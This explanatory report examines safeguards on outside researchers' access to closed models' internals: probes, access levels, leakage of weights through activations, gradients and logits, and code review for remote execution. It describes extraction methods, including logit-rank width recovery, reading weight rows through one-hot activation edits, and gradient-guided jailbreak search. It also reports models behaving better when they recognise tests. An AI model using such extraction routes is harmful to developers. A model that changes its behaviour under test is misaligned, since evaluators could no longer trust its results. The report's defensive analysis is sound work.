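# Technical safeguards on outside researchers' access to the internals of closed AI models

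## What could a researcher's query leak, and to whom?

A closed AI model runs on its developer's servers, and everyone else reaches it through a website or a programming interface (API). The strongest language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. The developer mainly keeps back the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model without the developer. Academics, non-profit evaluators and government institutes study these models from outside, mostly by sending in text and reading what comes back. Some of them want to look at the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, or to change those numbers and see what happens.

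A developer can let outside researchers study a model's internals without giving them the weights. Under remote execution, the researcher sends code or instructions, the developer's servers run them, and only the result comes back. But every result reveals some information, and a patient or clever person might collect enough of it to rebuild part of the model. Developers can limit this leakage by reviewing the researcher's code, running it on sealed hardware, returning only summaries, adding noise, training the researcher's tools on the developer's servers, capping the number of queries and keeping logs. The value of these safeguards depends on what a query can leak and to whom.

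### Tokens, activations, logits, gradients

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Attention, a component of each layer, lets a position draw on the positions before it, so the vector at the last word of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt.

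After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation vector *h* by a matrix *W*, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). *W* has *d* rows, where *d* is the length of *h*, and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product, *z* = *hW*, contains the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

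A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit for "Rome", would change if any one of the numbers used to compute it increased slightly. Those numbers may be in the input, the activations or the weights, and the gradient covers all of them at once. Developers train models with gradients on the weights. Researchers mostly want gradients on inputs and activations, to find out which words mattered to an answer or to search for inputs that make the model fail.

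The simplest way to use activations is to train a linear probe. The researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, saves the activation at one layer for each, and fits a weighted sum of its numbers that separates one label from the other. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Caught in the Act* with deceptive and non-deceptive arguments written by open Llama and Qwen models. Their best probes told the two apart more than 90% of the time. On the smallest models, with 1.5 billion weights, the probes did no better than chance. On larger models, they worked best in the middle layers.

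*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a researcher fits a "truth" probe only on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the data cannot show whether the probe tracks the true answer or the answer the task calls for, because the two are the same in every example. They differ only in deceptive contexts. There, the probe's scores for tracking each one (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) add up to exactly 1, so a probe that scores 0.9 on one, for example, scores 0.1 on the other. Researchers therefore have to come back with new contrasts and new data, and an access scheme should not assume one query per question.

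Activation patching both reads and changes the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that place carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the fact. Steering, in which the researcher adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, also intervenes in the computation.

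### Why outsiders ask for this

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave the case its first full statement. Someone who can only send prompts can prove that a failure exists, by finding a prompt that triggers it. They can hardly ever show that a failure is absent, because there are far too many possible prompts. Take sycophancy, the habit of pandering to the user. An auditor could collect a thousand conversations in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike and still have missed the bad ones. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals which of the two the user had claimed to be, that would be stronger evidence. (Not proof: the classifier may just be a weak one.)

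A more pressing reason has appeared since. Models now often recognise tests, and some behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove its speculation about being under test, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Anyone who can read the reasoning can see such speculation. But when Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model put into words, so an outsider with only the text would have missed most of it. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, which gives it an interest in better access, but the developers did or took part in the work that produced these numbers.

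One argument for limiting researchers to prompts is that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point and treats black-box access, meaning access to outputs only, as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper also says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That advantage now looks weaker, because some models behave differently when they are being tested.

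### What there is to lose

The first thing a query could leak is the model's weights, because the internals are closely related to them. In the simplest model, which multiplies its input by a single row of weights, the gradient with respect to the input is that row of weights. Real models are much more complicated, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite earlier attacks as grounds for thinking that activations and gradients could let someone recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even the weights. A rule that weights must never leave the building does not rule this out. Casper and colleagues observe that a small subset of the weights would probably be of little use to a thief, while the products of weights and the activations that feed into them might allow reconstruction.

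A query can easily leak part of the model's architecture. Anyone who receives a single activation vector can learn the model's width by counting the vector's entries. Queries can also leak training data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes attacks that infer whether a given document was in the training set, or reconstruct samples from it.

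Queries could also leak the model's capabilities to a competitor, who can copy them without seeing the weights. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains another model to imitate the first. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through automated queries. Ordinary outputs would have been enough for that, but activations would give the imitating model more to learn from.

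Knowledge of how to get past safety training differs from the other possible leaks because it can be tiny. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-guided search on an open model and then trying the resulting text on the closed ones. An attacker with gradients from the closed model could run the search on it directly. The search produces a short string that looks like gibberish, so no cap on the size of results will catch it.

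### Who might take it

The most obvious danger is a dishonest researcher, who already has a login and a legitimate reason to use it. Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote evaluations from one to five on the attacker's capacity and on intent, meaning how much the threat depends on a motivated actor. They give a rogue contractor the lowest score for capacity and the highest for intent.

A researcher backed by a competitor or a state has more capacity to exploit the answers to queries. Tlaie and Farrell give their highest score on both scales to a government programme that breaks into the evaluation systems. Such a programme could also recruit or place a researcher, whose queries would look like anyone else's while specialists elsewhere worked on the answers. Know-how may also leak without anyone meaning harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may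 carry it from one to the next. Casper and colleagues fairly reply that developers hire each other's staff all the time, so employees may well be the bigger leak.

An attacker needs only a phishing email to steal an honest evaluator's credentials and use their access. Sometimes the leak is a mistake with no adversary involved, such as when an evaluator posts an access key in public or two projects share a badly configured test environment. Meta's LLaMA weights reached the open internet in 2023 after the company had distributed them to approved researchers.

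These sources need different remedies. A contract with penalties may deter a researcher who has a career to lose, but not a foreign intelligence service or a phisher who never signed it. A hardware login key stops the phisher but doesn't prevent misuse by the researcher who owns the key. The best protection against honest mistakes is to limit what is stored on the researcher's laptop.

### Access levels and risk ratings

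Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL), which bundle access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

- AL1 is black-box. The evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, including the model's written reasoning, and can test versions without refusal training.
- AL2 is grey-box. It adds the log-probabilities of output tokens, control over how the model samples them, responses from the safety filters, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.
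- AL3 is white-box. Full activations, gradients and logits arrive only here, along with fine-tuning towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing.

Most interpretability research therefore needs AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but put partial access to selected activations in AL2, so a contract for "AL2" access would need to define the term. Remote execution fits neither scheme neatly. Casper and colleagues' term "de facto white-box" access better describes its aim, which is to let the researcher run any white-box analysis without being able to copy the parameters.

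Hurel and colleagues wrote for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their main product is a matrix that rates types of access against risks. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism of the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. Three rows are most relevant here.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
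|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
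| Access persistence (access that outlives its permission) | Medium | Not rated | High |

The taskforce considers writing to a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Its ratings are expert judgements from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations, which involved 39 experts in all and had support from Google. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Many of the threats have no public incident behind them. The real cases in the paper include a former Google employee under indictment for taking trade secrets and a criminal chatbot that its maker built on an open model. None of the cases is a leak through an internal-access query (a request that reads or changes activations or gradients).

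The matrix's rows are also too coarse for this question. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, but the concern the matrix lists under theft is direct exfiltration of weights. A service that returns only activations ought to rate lower, though how much lower should be measured rather than judged in a workshop. "Writing" similarly combines activation patching with fine-tuning. The concerns listed under manipulation are poisoned training, backdoors and removed safety controls, all of which persist, whereas a patched activation is gone when the run ends. Steering can still switch off a refusal during that run, so the high rating for safety bypass seems fair.

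For most of these risks Hurel and colleagues also list controls, which they sort into technical, procedural and contractual:

- Against theft: enclaves (hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator), environments that allow no export, logging of sessions, screening of staff, and clauses on destroying data.
- Against capability reconstruction: differential privacy (noise with a mathematical guarantee) for data, interfaces cut down to one evaluation task, review of query patterns, and a ban on collecting data for distillation.
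- Against jailbreaks and weaponisation: sandboxed fine-tuning, time limits on adversarial testing, vetting, and agreements on disclosure.
- Against accidents, stolen logins and lingering access: security training, multifactor authentication, hardware keys, and credentials that expire by themselves.

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and responsibility for most of the others is shared. The list has no entry for model manipulation, even though by the taskforce's own ratings it is one of the risks that make writing to internals so dangerous. The list also doesn't cover how well each control works or what research it would prevent.

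### One query, from submission to record

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the deception probe on a closed model. The script runs 2,000 labelled statements through the model, saves the activation at one middle layer for each statement, fits the probe and reports its accuracy.

The developer can first intervene before the researcher's script runs, by having a person or program read it or by allowing only operations from an approved list. The researcher can write and debug the script beforehand on a mock model, a stand-in with the same interface. Review should catch a line that quietly returns the activations along with the accuracy. It may also expose any test questions in the script to the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want secure environments to keep the developer from observing the tests, so that it cannot train its model to pass them.

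The researcher's script has to run on the machine that holds the weights, where a hostile program could do the most harm. An enclave can seal off the computation, and Tlaie and Farrell add network isolation and bandwidth limits, so that an intruder who gets in cannot extract much data at once.

The result can also leak information about the model. The same analysis could return 2,000 activation vectors, the one vector of coefficients that makes up the probe, or a single percentage. The developer can release only the percentage, add noise to it, or fit the probe on its own servers and keep the probe there.

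A single percentage reveals almost nothing, but ten thousand of them, on inputs chosen to extract information, might reveal more. The developer may therefore count each researcher's queries and stop answering after a limit. This works only if the developer knows who is asking, since one person may hold several accounts under different names.

The last safeguard is a log of who ran which code, when, and what came back. It can show, for example, that someone used a researcher's login at four in the morning from a country the researcher has never visited, but it cannot retrieve a vector that has already left the system.

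## How much about the weights can one query reveal?

A developer who wants to limit a researcher's queries, or charge for them, has to know how much each one gives away. The number of bits in an answer is easy to count but can mislead, because an enormous answer may reveal very little about the weights and a tiny one may reveal something the developer badly wanted to keep secret. The amount of information an answer holds about the weights also differs from how useful the answer is to someone rebuilding the model.

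A safe with a four-digit code shows the difference between the size of a message and the information it gives about a secret. The code is one of 10,000 possibilities, so it is worth about 13.3 bits. Suppose an employee sends a burglar a full page of text in which the only relevant line says that the code is an even number. The page is thousands of bits long but gives only one bit of information about the code. A second copy doubles the size and adds no information. If the page instead mentioned a loose panel at the back of the safe, it would give no information about the code but would be much more useful to the burglar.

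### Size, information and usefulness

An answer of *n* bits can take at most 2ⁿ different values, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidate models. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Extraction meets Distillation*: a label picked from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 classes. They point out that this limits what one response can contain but does not show how many responses an attacker needs.

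The measure of information is the mutual information between the weights and the answer. Write θ for all the weights and A for the answer. Then

I(θ; A) = H(θ) − H(θ | A).

H(θ), the entropy of the weights, is the attacker's uncertainty in bits about them before the answer arrives. H(θ | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between the two cannot exceed the size of the answer. It also cannot exceed H(θ), so no number of queries can reveal more than H(θ) bits about the weights.

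If the attacker knows exactly what the query computes and the developer adds no randomness, the weights determine the answer. The mutual information between the weights and the answer then equals H(A), the attacker's uncertainty about the answer before seeing it, so a more predictable answer reveals less about the weights.

Usefulness has no such formula, because it depends on the attacker's goal, prior knowledge and computing power. A thief who wants a working copy does not need the exact weights, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small classifiers using gradients, activations and even the original weights. On the two smallest, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of inputs not used in the fitting. When one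 step of the attack was run without the original weights, it got more of the signs wrong, but agreement stayed high, so the copy might still be good enough for a competitor.

### One large model in numbers

To make the sizes concrete, this section uses an imaginary reference model, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights. Most of the weights are in parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each weight takes up 8 bits, so the model is 1 terabyte (TB). It has 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each number in its activations and logits takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

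One activation vector is then 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 20 kilobytes (kB). A 1,000-token prompt produces one vector per token per layer, or 80,000 vectors totaling 1.6 gigabytes (GB). After 625 such prompts, the researcher has received as many bytes as the weights contain.

| Answer | Size | Answers that equal the weights in size |
|---|---|---|
| A score | 10 bits | 800 billion |
| One token out of 100,000 | about 17 bits | about 480 billion |
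| One activation vector | 20 kB | 50 million |
| Logits for the whole vocabulary | 200 kB | 5 million |
| Activations at all layers for 1,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 625 |

At one score per second, 800 billion queries would take about 25,000 years, but 625 prompts are a small experiment. The deception probe described earlier needs 2,000 statements, but saving only one vector for each produces 40 megabytes, or 1/25,000 of the model's size.

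Gradients on activations are the same size as the activations. A gradient on all the weights has a trillion entries and would be 2 TB at 16 bits, so a single answer would be twice the size of the model.

### Why activations usually reveal less than their size

The activations from 625 prompts almost certainly reveal much less than the whole model. If they revealed all of it, no developer could ever return raw activations. They reveal less because an attacker can predict much of what comes back. Running the same prompt twice returns 3.2 GB, but the second 1.6 GB contains nothing new. Since each layer only adjusts the vector it receives, the vector after layer 41 will also resemble the one after layer 40. And activations cannot depend on an expert that none of the prompt's tokens passed through, however many gigabytes the developer returns.

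Gradients on weights are even more redundant. For a single token, the gradient on a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so all 100 million entries can be computed from 20,000 numbers.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related redundancy in the outputs of a wide range of models. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on other prompts that were unrelated or even nonsensical. Someone who has those outputs can therefore partly predict the model's output on a new prompt.

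Redundancy is not a guarantee, though. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) examines how many inputs it takes to identify a fully connected network, one in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. If the attacker sees only outputs, the paper's theorem calls for about twice as many inputs as the network has weights. If the attacker sees the activations at every layer, slightly more inputs than the widest layer has neurons are enough, because someone who knows what went into a layer and what came out only has to solve linear equations.

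A plain network with the reference model's 80 layers and width of 10,000 would have about 8 billion weights. The theorem requires about 16 billion inputs if the researcher sees only the outputs, but 10,001 if the researcher sees all the activations. The activations for those inputs total about 8 billion numbers, or one per weight, so here they contain almost no redundancy and the ceiling is close to the true figure.

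The theorem does not cover the reference model. It assumes exact values and a smooth activation function that the attacker can invert. For attention, Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the number of inputs grows with the width times the number of attention heads. They leave out normalisation and the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a mixture-of-experts model's weights. Activations from ordinary text are also probably much more alike than the theorem's inputs, but a developer who relies on this redundancy is assuming that the researcher will send only ordinary text.

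An experiment gives some idea of the gap in practice. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a single transformer layer of up to about a million weights from chosen inputs and the resulting output vectors. Each output vector contained 256 numbers, and at the largest size the attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 vectors per weight, or between 67 and 120 numbers for every weight recovered. Either the outputs were highly redundant or the attack wasted much of the information in them, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

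All of this assumes that the answer is an activation. If a researcher's code can read the weights, it can copy 20,000 of them into a result that looks like a 20 kB activation vector. Every bit of that answer is new to the attacker, and 50 million such answers contain the entire model. A 10-bit score can likewise hold 10 bits of a weight. Each answer then leaks as many bits about the weights as its size allows, so developers need to keep operations that read weights out of submitted code. A cap on outgoing bytes is also worth having in case such an operation gets through.

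### How logits give away the width

The best-known leak from production language models was tiny by comparison and came from the logits. Since the logits are *z* = *hW*, every logit vector is a sum of the rows of *W*, each multiplied by one entry of the final activation vector *h*. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a *W* with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If *h* is (a, b), the logits are (a, b, 2a + b). Someone who collects a few of these vectors will notice that the last number is always twice the first plus the second. Only two of the three entries can vary freely, which matches the model's width of 2.

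The same thing happens at full size. Suppose an attacker puts many logit vectors into a table, one per row. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others, and it cannot exceed the model's width. In the reference model, the first 10,000 logit vectors will normally each add something new, and the next will be a combination of those before it. By then the attacker has received 2 GB and can tell what the width is. If they had thought every width up to 16,384 equally likely, they have learned 14 bits of information.

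From that point on, logit vectors are also mostly predictable. The attacker can calculate 90,000 of the 100,000 entries from the other 10,000, so a 200 kB answer contains at most 20 kB of new information.

Two teams published this argument independently in March 2024. APIs at the time returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature known as logit bias. With enough queries, users could combine the two features to work out the whole logit vector.

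Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For the small models ada and babbage, they recovered the widths, 1,024 and 2,048, and then all of *W* for $4 and $12, though with its rows mixed in a way that nobody can undo from the outputs alone. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800. They estimated that the full matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not try to recover it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

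Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had no such confirmation. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and found that the rank leveled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about as many for each token. The width is only about a dozen bits of information, but it gave them a rough estimate of the model's size, which OpenAI kept secret.

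The two teams disagreed about the harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences but found it alarming that anyone could extract exact weights from a production model at all. Finlayson and colleagues called the leak a feature, because the set of logit vectors a model can produce works as a signature that outsiders can use to detect when a provider swaps or updates a model without announcing it. They also argued that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model, which seems right. The more lasting lesson for developers is that the API's designers did not foresee the leak.

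Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. The attack became more expensive but remained possible, because an attacker can still raise a token's score step by step until the model picks it. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs this way would cost about $16,000, compared with about $500 using log-probabilities. Each answer in the slower attack is a single token, which holds at most 17 bits of information. OpenAI let users adjust the scores of at most 300 tokens at a time, which lowers the limit to about 8 bits. Carlini and colleagues calculated that their best version of the attack needed less than twice the minimum number of queries possible under this lower limit.

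*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the major models no longer supported the queries used in the attack. Removing logit bias altogether would also have stopped the attack, but people use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

This issue still matters for outside researchers because many want access to logits restored. Hurel and colleagues list logits under grey-box access, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with that level of access could infer a model's width from log-probabilities. Width is the length of the model's activation vectors, so a developer that returns logits reveals that length even if it hides the activations.

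Even fewer bits can help an attacker. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses. It is right more than 95% of the time after eight exchanges. Picking one version out of 42 takes 5.4 bits, and the attacker can then choose attacks that suit that version.

### What attacks could do by late 2026

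In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights beyond the last layer. Earlier attacks had recovered entire networks, but only very small ones, and the team listed four obstacles to using those attacks on a production language model. Production models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to the input and measure how the output changes. They contain attention, normalisation and activation functions that the earlier attacks could not handle. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision. The models are also orders of magnitude larger than the networks those attacks had recovered.

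Researchers have since overcome several of these obstacles, at least on small test models. The attack by Zheng and colleagues works with attention, normalisation and two standard types of feed-forward layer. It also works when the layer computes with 16-bit numbers, although the copy is then less exact. Its outputs differ from the original's by up to 0.8% in the coarsest format, compared with almost nothing at 64 bits. The attacker knows the architecture but sees only the vector at the last position. Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues on small models with several layers. That attack relied on the target model using 128-bit arithmetic.

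These were synthetic test models, not parts of a trained language model. The one in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also had no positional encoding, the component that marks the order of the tokens. A million weights is only a millionth of the weights in the reference model.

Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can feed in any vector up to a certain length. No public API allows this, because users can submit only tokens, but a service for interpretability research might. Activation patching and steering both write vectors into the middle of the computation. If researchers can choose those vectors freely and read the activations after the next layer, the service offers roughly the interface that the attack assumes. Nobody has shown that the attack would then work on a large model, but the service's main protection would be the model's size and depth, which leaves it less protected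 than a public API.

For a network with one hidden layer, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that an attacker who sees gradients needs roughly *d* times fewer queries than one who sees only outputs, where *d* is the number of inputs to the network. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 10,000 times fewer queries. But each gradient contains *d* numbers and each output only one, so the attacker needs about the same amount of data either way. In this case, the amount of data returned is a much better measure of how much has leaked than the number of queries.

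*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour, points out that "one query" is not a consistent unit, since one gradient response can return a vector with many entries. The survey also warns against attributing every stronger attack to the extra data, because sometimes the attacker just had a better method.

No published attack appears to have extracted more from a production model than the 2024 attacks did. In November 2026, *From Models to Services* still used the work of Carlini and colleagues as its example of recovering weights through a production API.

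### Putting a price on each query

If a developer could measure how much each query leaks, it could charge for the leak or stop answering when the total got too high. Two early proposals tried to measure this leak for ordinary classifiers. In 2018, Kesarwani and colleagues designed a monitor that fits a decision tree, a simple model, to each user's queries and answers so far. The monitor measures the information gain, meaning how much of the original model's behaviour the tree captures, and warns the owner when it gets too high. It can also pool the queries and answers of several users who may be working together.

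Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a user's machine should have to solve a puzzle, called a proof of work, before the user can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the query reveals more. They measured how much a query reveals by its privacy loss, a quantity from differential privacy. By their figures, an attacker could need up to 100 times as much computation to extract the model, while an ordinary user would need at most twice as much.

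Both schemes estimate the leak indirectly. Kesarwani and colleagues measure how well a user could imitate the model, which is closer to measuring the imitation's usefulness than the information revealed about the weights. Dziedzic and colleagues use a privacy cost that was designed to protect training data. Both schemes also depend on attackers' queries revealing more than honest users' queries do. Interpretability researchers would fit badly into such a scheme because they deliberately look for strange inputs, so they would face the same obstacles as attackers. A state-backed attacker could buy more computers to overcome those obstacles.

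An estimate of how much a query reveals would also be too low for attackers if it were based on typical queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that attackers targeting linear models pick the inputs that reveal the most about the parameters. The developer would have to base the estimate on the most revealing query that the interface permits.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, came closest to measuring the leak per query in large language models. They estimated the mutual information between what a user sees and a secret, such as a hidden system prompt or an article that they had made the model forget. Across seven models, attacks that adapt to earlier answers needed half as many queries when each answer leaked twice as many bits. Attacks that saw only text took about a thousand queries, while those that also saw logits took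 about a hundred. But the secrets in these experiments are far smaller than a trillion weights, and the estimates are lower bounds on the leak, whereas a developer that wants to promise a limit on the leak needs an upper bound.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) instead counts how many models on a list of candidates still fit the answers. This method needs a list, and the reference model's 8 trillion bits have too many possible settings to list (2 to the power of 8 trillion).

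Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many bits about the weights one activation or gradient from a large model reveals. One difficulty is that calculating mutual information requires the probability an attacker would assign to every possible set of weights, and no one knows how to write that down for a trained model. *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving that someone has stolen a model, describes a similar problem with the inputs and outputs of deep networks. These generally have no well-defined distribution, so nobody can compute their mutual information directly.

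Researchers could get a rough figure by giving an attacker more and more activations from an open model and checking how many weights the attacker recovers. The result would hold only for the attacks they tried, and a better attack could soon overturn it, whereas the byte count doesn't depend on which attack is used.

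## What does checking a researcher's code before it runs prevent?

A script that copies model weights into its results leaks as many bits as the results can hold. To prevent this, a developer can have people read and approve each script before it runs, or use software that accepts only experiments built from a fixed set of operations. Both methods stop crude theft well, but neither makes it easy to verify that a number in the results means what the researcher says it means.

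### Approval by the owner

PySyft is a Python library for running code on data or models that the code's author may not see. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes it, tried it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Nothing secret was at stake. The old open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's private tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure that would work like this for the deception probe:

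1. The developer publishes a mock model with fabricated contents, so the researcher can learn how to request an activation without learning anything about the real ones.
2. The researcher writes the script and debugs it on the mock model, using any Python packages they like.
3. The researcher submits the script with input, output and runtime policies. The input policy might name the model and the 2,000 statements, the output policy might let only the accuracy leave, and the runtime policy might permit a single run.
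4. The owner of the model and the owner of the test data each read the code and policies, then sign them.
5. The server runs the code and sends the result to the people the owners agreed on. Special hardware can prove to both owners that this is the code they signed.

A reviewer should notice a line that contacts an outside address or returns raw activations. Many such lines will have been left in by accident after debugging. Requiring approval also makes a stolen login less useful, because a phisher can submit a script but cannot approve it on the developer's behalf.

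The packages that a script imports are a weak point. A 50-line script can import libraries with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which no reviewer will read for each request. An attacker could hide the code that causes a leak in an obscure package and submit a script that looks innocent. The developer should therefore choose the packages and their versions itself, even if some researchers have to do without their favourite tools.

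### An experiment as a graph

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed at Northeastern University, relies on software to check researchers' code. It lets researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator run experiments on a supercomputer. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service hosts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its restrictions are meant to stop users who share a model from interfering with each other's work, since the weights don't need to be kept secret.

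Researchers use NDIF through a Python library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the researcher writes what looks like normal code, but NNsight records each operation as a node in an intervention graph instead of running it. Arrows in the graph show which operations use which results. Arrows called getters bring values from the model into the graph, and arrows called setters send values back. The graph cannot contain loops, so an edit can never depend on a value that the model computes from that same edit.

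The researcher marks the values to keep, and NNsight sends the graph of operations to the server. The server permits only operations on an allow-list, runs them between the model's own steps, and returns the marked values. In one example, the graph sets three numbers inside layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 and saves the logits. The altered model continues the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie".

NDIF's server receives a description of the experiment instead of a program. If the list of allowed operations includes addition, multiplication and sorting but nothing that opens a network connection, no combination of those operations can open one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that runs whatever code the researcher writes. Sharing a copy of the model would be unsafe with Garçon, so each user needs a separate one, while NDIF's users can share.

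The paper encourages companies to adopt the same approach for closed models and calls this technically feasible. Companies would need tighter rules, though, because NDIF blocks direct access to the weights but a researcher can still read them indirectly using only permitted operations. The "lie" example edits a step that multiplies a vector by a weight matrix. If the researcher sets that vector to (1, 0, 0, ...), the product is the first row of the matrix. Setting it to (0, 1, 0, ...) gives the second row, and the other rows can be read the same way. In the reference model, each row would contain 10,000 weights. The researcher can set a different vector at each position in the prompt, so one request with a 1,000-token prompt could return up to 10 million weights.

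Even if edits are banned, a researcher who can read the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication can solve for the matrix. In the reference model, about 10,000 pairs of final activation vectors and logits would be enough to recover all of *W*, the matrix that maps the vectors to the logits.

The developer of a closed model would have to stop researchers from seeing both the input and the output of any single multiplication, for example by allowing reads and edits only between whole layers. This would make theft much harder, but it would also rule out a lot of work on individual neurons and attention heads.

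### Back to ordinary Python

NNsight has since stopped relying on the graph. According to its guide, the library extracts the researcher's code, compiles it and runs it directly as Python, in a thread that waits for the model to compute each value the code needs. An update by Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) sends functions to NDIF as source code and can send the researcher's own modules with them. Users should write "ordinary Python", and the same code runs remotely, according to the package page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026.

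This is more convenient for researchers, who can now use a normal "if" statement that depends on an activation. But the server again receives a Python program, which can do anything that the environment it runs in doesn't prevent. Submitted experiments are no longer limited to a few simple operations, so they can't be assumed safe for that reason.

NDIF now seems to restrict this code partly with an allow-list of Python modules, which its documentation lists as a topic under remote execution. This is a much coarser filter than a list of allowed operations. For example, NumPy, a popular numerical library, can write files as well as add numbers. The documentation of PandasAI, a data-analysis tool with a similar list, warns that adding a library to the list makes arbitrary code execution possible through that library.

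Python code can also reach a forbidden function in many indirect ways. Hydra, a tool for configuring Python programs, blocks Python's `inspect` module because it exposes live objects inside the running program. Even unpacking a request can be dangerous, because Python's standard pickle format executes code when a program loads it, according to Unit 42, a security research team. NNsight packages its requests with a related tool, so a server that unpacks a request before checking it may already have run harmful code.

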